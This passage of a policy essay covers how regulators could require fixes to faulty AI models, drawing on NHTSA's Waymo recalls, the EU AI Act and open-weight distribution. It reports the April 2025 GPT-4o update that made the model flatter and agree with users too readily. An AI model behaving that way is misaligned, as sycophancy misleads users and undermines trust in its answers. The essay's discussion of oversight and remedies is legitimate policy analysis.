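OpenAI used two of these in April 2025, without any agency telling it to. On 25 April it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and agree with them far too readily. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on 27 April and the next day began a full rollback that took about 24 hours. It explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that its test scores had looked good and users in a trial had seemed to like the update. Some of its expert testers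 had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases checked for flattery.

This is a good precedent for speed and for publishing an explanation, but it depended on the fault being obvious to millions of people within a weekend. A fault that appears once in 1,000 long conversations wouldn't cause the same embarrassment, so a developer would have less reason to act without an order.

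Withdrawing a model can also hurt people. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users objected that it soon brought the older model back for paying customers. Some users had grown attached to it. Such attachment justifies giving notice and support to people who use a model as a companion, but it's a poor reason to leave a dangerous feature running.

A developer can often limit a feature while it works on a better fix, as Waymo did twice in 2026. In a recall over flooded roads, Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps, and NHTSA told it to file an amended report describing the permanent remedy. After trouble in construction zones, it restricted freeway driving until it understood the causes. It began updating the software on 16 June and resuming freeway trips on 25 June, according to the recall report on NHTSA's website. For the chatbot, a similar stopgap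 would be to end companion conversations after 200 messages and hand the user over to a crisis line where needed.

The developer should pay for all of this. Downstream companies should get the corrected model at the old price, and users should get a refund if the remedy removes a feature they paid for.

### Who can require a fix in Europe

The AI Office's power to require a remedy comes from the European Commission's *Article 93*, which lets the Commission "request" that a developer comply with Articles 53 and 54, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Despite the word "request", a developer that refuses can be fined.

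The Commission can ask a developer to comply with certain articles, but Article 55, which contains the duties to assess and reduce systemic risk, isn't one of them. It can still ask the developer to reduce systemic risk, but only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" at EU level. The provision on restricting or withdrawing a model requires only that the measure be necessary and appropriate. It would be odd to use the harsher power on weaker evidence, so in practice the AI Office will probably want an evaluation first, which makes access for testing even more important.

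### Models that anyone can download

Some developers publish their models' weights. Anyone can then copy the model, change it and run it on their own computers, and the developer can't update or delete those copies. NHTSA had a similar problem with DTN's air bag inflators, because nobody had a list of the cars that contained them.

A developer can still stop distributing the faulty version, publish a corrected one and put a warning where people download the model. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can label or remove copies, including modified ones they can identify. Companies that offer the model to the public can switch to the corrected version, and the agency can require this of them directly, since they control the product people use.

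None of these measures would stop someone who wants the dangerous version. They would work much better for the self-harm fault, which most companies would want to fix, than for a weakness that lets people obtain instructions for a poison. The strongest protection against that kind of weakness is to test before publishing the weights, because no later order can retrieve them.

### How Waymo's fix fell short

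Waymo designs its cars to avoid holding up buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. Some cars then stopped for a school bus, classified themselves as blocking it and drove on while its stop arm was still out. Waymo identified the behaviour in October and finished updating all 3,067 affected cars on 17 November, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

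NHTSA apparently didn't know this. On 24 November, ODI's director, Tanya Topka (2025), asked Waymo in *School Bus Follow Up Austin* whether it had developed a fix and planned to file a recall. By then the Austin school district had documented 19 incidents. Waymo decided on a recall on 2 December and filed it on 10 December. Every car already had the new software when Waymo filed, so the recall would have counted as complete from the start if success were measured by the number of cars updated.

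Two days after the filing, The Washington Times (2025) reported that Austin school officials knew of at least three incidents since the update. Another followed on 12 January 2026. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, described it in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The car stopped for the bus and sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and there was no crash.

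The software may have worked as Waymo intended that morning, since the car did stop. But Waymo had fixed one cause of the behaviour, and this incident had a different one. In its December letter, NHTSA had defined the problem more broadly, as passing, for any reason, a school bus that was loading or unloading. In its first question, NHTSA asked about the role of remote assistants, 40 days before one gave the wrong answer.

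On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006 into 2,895 cars, nearly three-quarters of those Waymo owns. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after the fix was supposedly complete. The agency will examine whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The query is not a finding that the fix failed.

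Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" and had "received no citations since March". *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) also reported the claim about citations. If the claim is correct, the cars may well have improved, but citations cover only violations that a camera or police officer catches, and schools close for much of the summer. The engineer Philip Koopman argues in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that, on the data he could find, Waymo performs far worse than human drivers around school buses, and that earlier improvements hadn't stopped the incidents.

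The rate of incidents per encounter with a stopped bus would settle much of this. NHTSA may be able to calculate it, because it asked Waymo for the number of encounters. The public can't, because NHTSA treated the total number of incidents as confidential in its opening summary, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) points out.

### Showing that a model's fix works

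An AI developer should have to show that the harmful behaviour has become rarer, whatever caused it. This takes more testing than finding the fault did. In the chatbot example, the researcher got three harmful replies in 3,000 attempts, or one in 1,000. Suppose the developer installs a fix and the next 3,000 replies are all harmless. As calculated earlier, a one-in-1,000 fault would produce no harmful replies in that many attempts about 5% of the time, so this result is only borderline evidence that the rate has fallen at all. To show that it has fallen at least tenfold, the developer would need about 30,000 harmless replies in a row, which would cost $1,500 at the earlier price of five cents each.

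The agency should test with conversations that the developer hasn't seen, because a filter that recognises the original transcript could pass a test that reuses it and miss everything else. It should also test ordinary conversations. A chatbot that ends the chat whenever someone mentions feeling sad would no longer produce the original kind of harmful reply, but might leave people without the help they need.

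After a recall, carmakers must send NHTSA eight quarterly reports and then three annual ones, as the agency reminded Waymo in a letter about the construction-zone recall. Few AI models stay in use for five years. A better schedule would be a check after a week, after 30 days and after each major update for a year, since later training can bring a fault back.

The people who reported the fault should be able to report its return without filing a new petition. Car law has a similar provision that lets anyone ask NHTSA for a hearing on whether a manufacturer has properly notified owners of a defect and remedied it. PRIA's *NHTSA Asks for Comments on Defect Hearing Petitions* (2025) summarises the agency's notice about those requests.

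### Private conversations and secrets

Removing a user's name from a conversation may not hide who they are, since people tell chatbots about their jobs, families and illnesses. Investigators should read only the conversations they need, on a secure system, and use software to count the rest. The agency should also promise not to pass conversations to the police or other officials unless somebody's life is in immediate danger. Without that promise, many people with the best evidence would never send it.

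Companies have legitimate secrets too. NHTSA told Waymo to submit any confidential document in two versions, one complete and one redacted for the public. If Waymo withheld a document as legally privileged, it had to list it and justify the claim. These rules would suit source code and training methods. But companies shouldn't be able to keep the number of failures or the number of conversations secret, because outsiders need both figures to judge whether a product has become safer.

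Some findings are dangerous to publish. If a prompt makes a model explain how to produce a poison, the agency should announce that the weakness exists and how serious it is, but keep the prompt secret until the developer has fixed the problem. The secrecy should expire after 90 days unless an independent reviewer extends it. Without that limit, a developer could use the secrecy to hide a flaw it doesn't intend to fix. For a model that anyone can download, the reviewer may have to extend the secrecy indefinitely, because unfixed copies will remain in use.

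### The developer's right to be heard

The agency should hear the developer's response before it orders anything expensive. The transcript could be false, a downstream company may have caused the fault, or the proposed filter might block thousands of useful medical answers for each harmful one it stops.

Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* shows that model developers have the procedural rights in Article 18 of the EU's 2019 market surveillance regulation. Article 18 normally gives a company at least ten working days to respond before the authority makes a decision. In an emergency the authority can act first, but it must then hear the company as soon as possible.

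A new rule governing the US Transportation Department's own rulemaking, guidance and enforcement took effect on 27 May 2026. PRIA describes it as restoring and improving earlier rules, which the department adopted in 2019 and repealed in 2021. The earlier rules committed the department to disclosing evidence in a company's favour and prevented officials from treating guidance as binding law.

Both are sensible protections for an AI developer. The second matters in practice because NHTSA set out much of its position on software defects in a guidance bulletin. An AI agency that relied on guidance for its definition of a defect could lose its first serious case on that point alone, so Congress should put the definition in the statute.

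### Who may stop a model?

NHTSA and the European Commission can each require a remedy without a judge's permission, and California's governor wants the state to have an emergency shutdown power.

A bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress, which Politico published as a confidential draft on 16 October 2026, would make stopping a model much harder. The government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Outside evaluators would not need a licence. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main AI bill already before Congress. The draft would also override some state laws, though Anthropic said this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

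There is a reasonable case for involving a judge. Hospitals and businesses may depend on a model, and a mistaken shutdown could hurt more people than the fault would. Officials can also have political motives, as Missouri's demand over the ranking of presidents suggests.

But "imminent" and "catastrophic" are both demanding standards, and a government may not be able to prove that a catastrophe is imminent until it is too late to prevent it. The self-harm chatbot would never qualify, however many people it harmed, because it harmed them one at a time. The Hugging Face breach probably wouldn't have qualified either, because the attack was over before OpenAI traced it to its own models.

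The standard should depend on how much the agency wants to stop. With good evidence of an unreasonable risk of serious harm, the agency should be able to require a warning, a filter or a limit on one feature without a judge's approval. In an emergency, it should also be able to suspend a whole model for up to 14 days, but it should have to hear the developer within two working days. Any longer suspension would need approval from a judge, who would ask whether the model has a defect and whether a narrower measure would be enough.

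For the chatbot, a narrower measure would almost certainly be enough. On the day it confirmed the danger, the agency could require the developer to switch off long companion conversations, without affecting people who use the same model to write spreadsheets.
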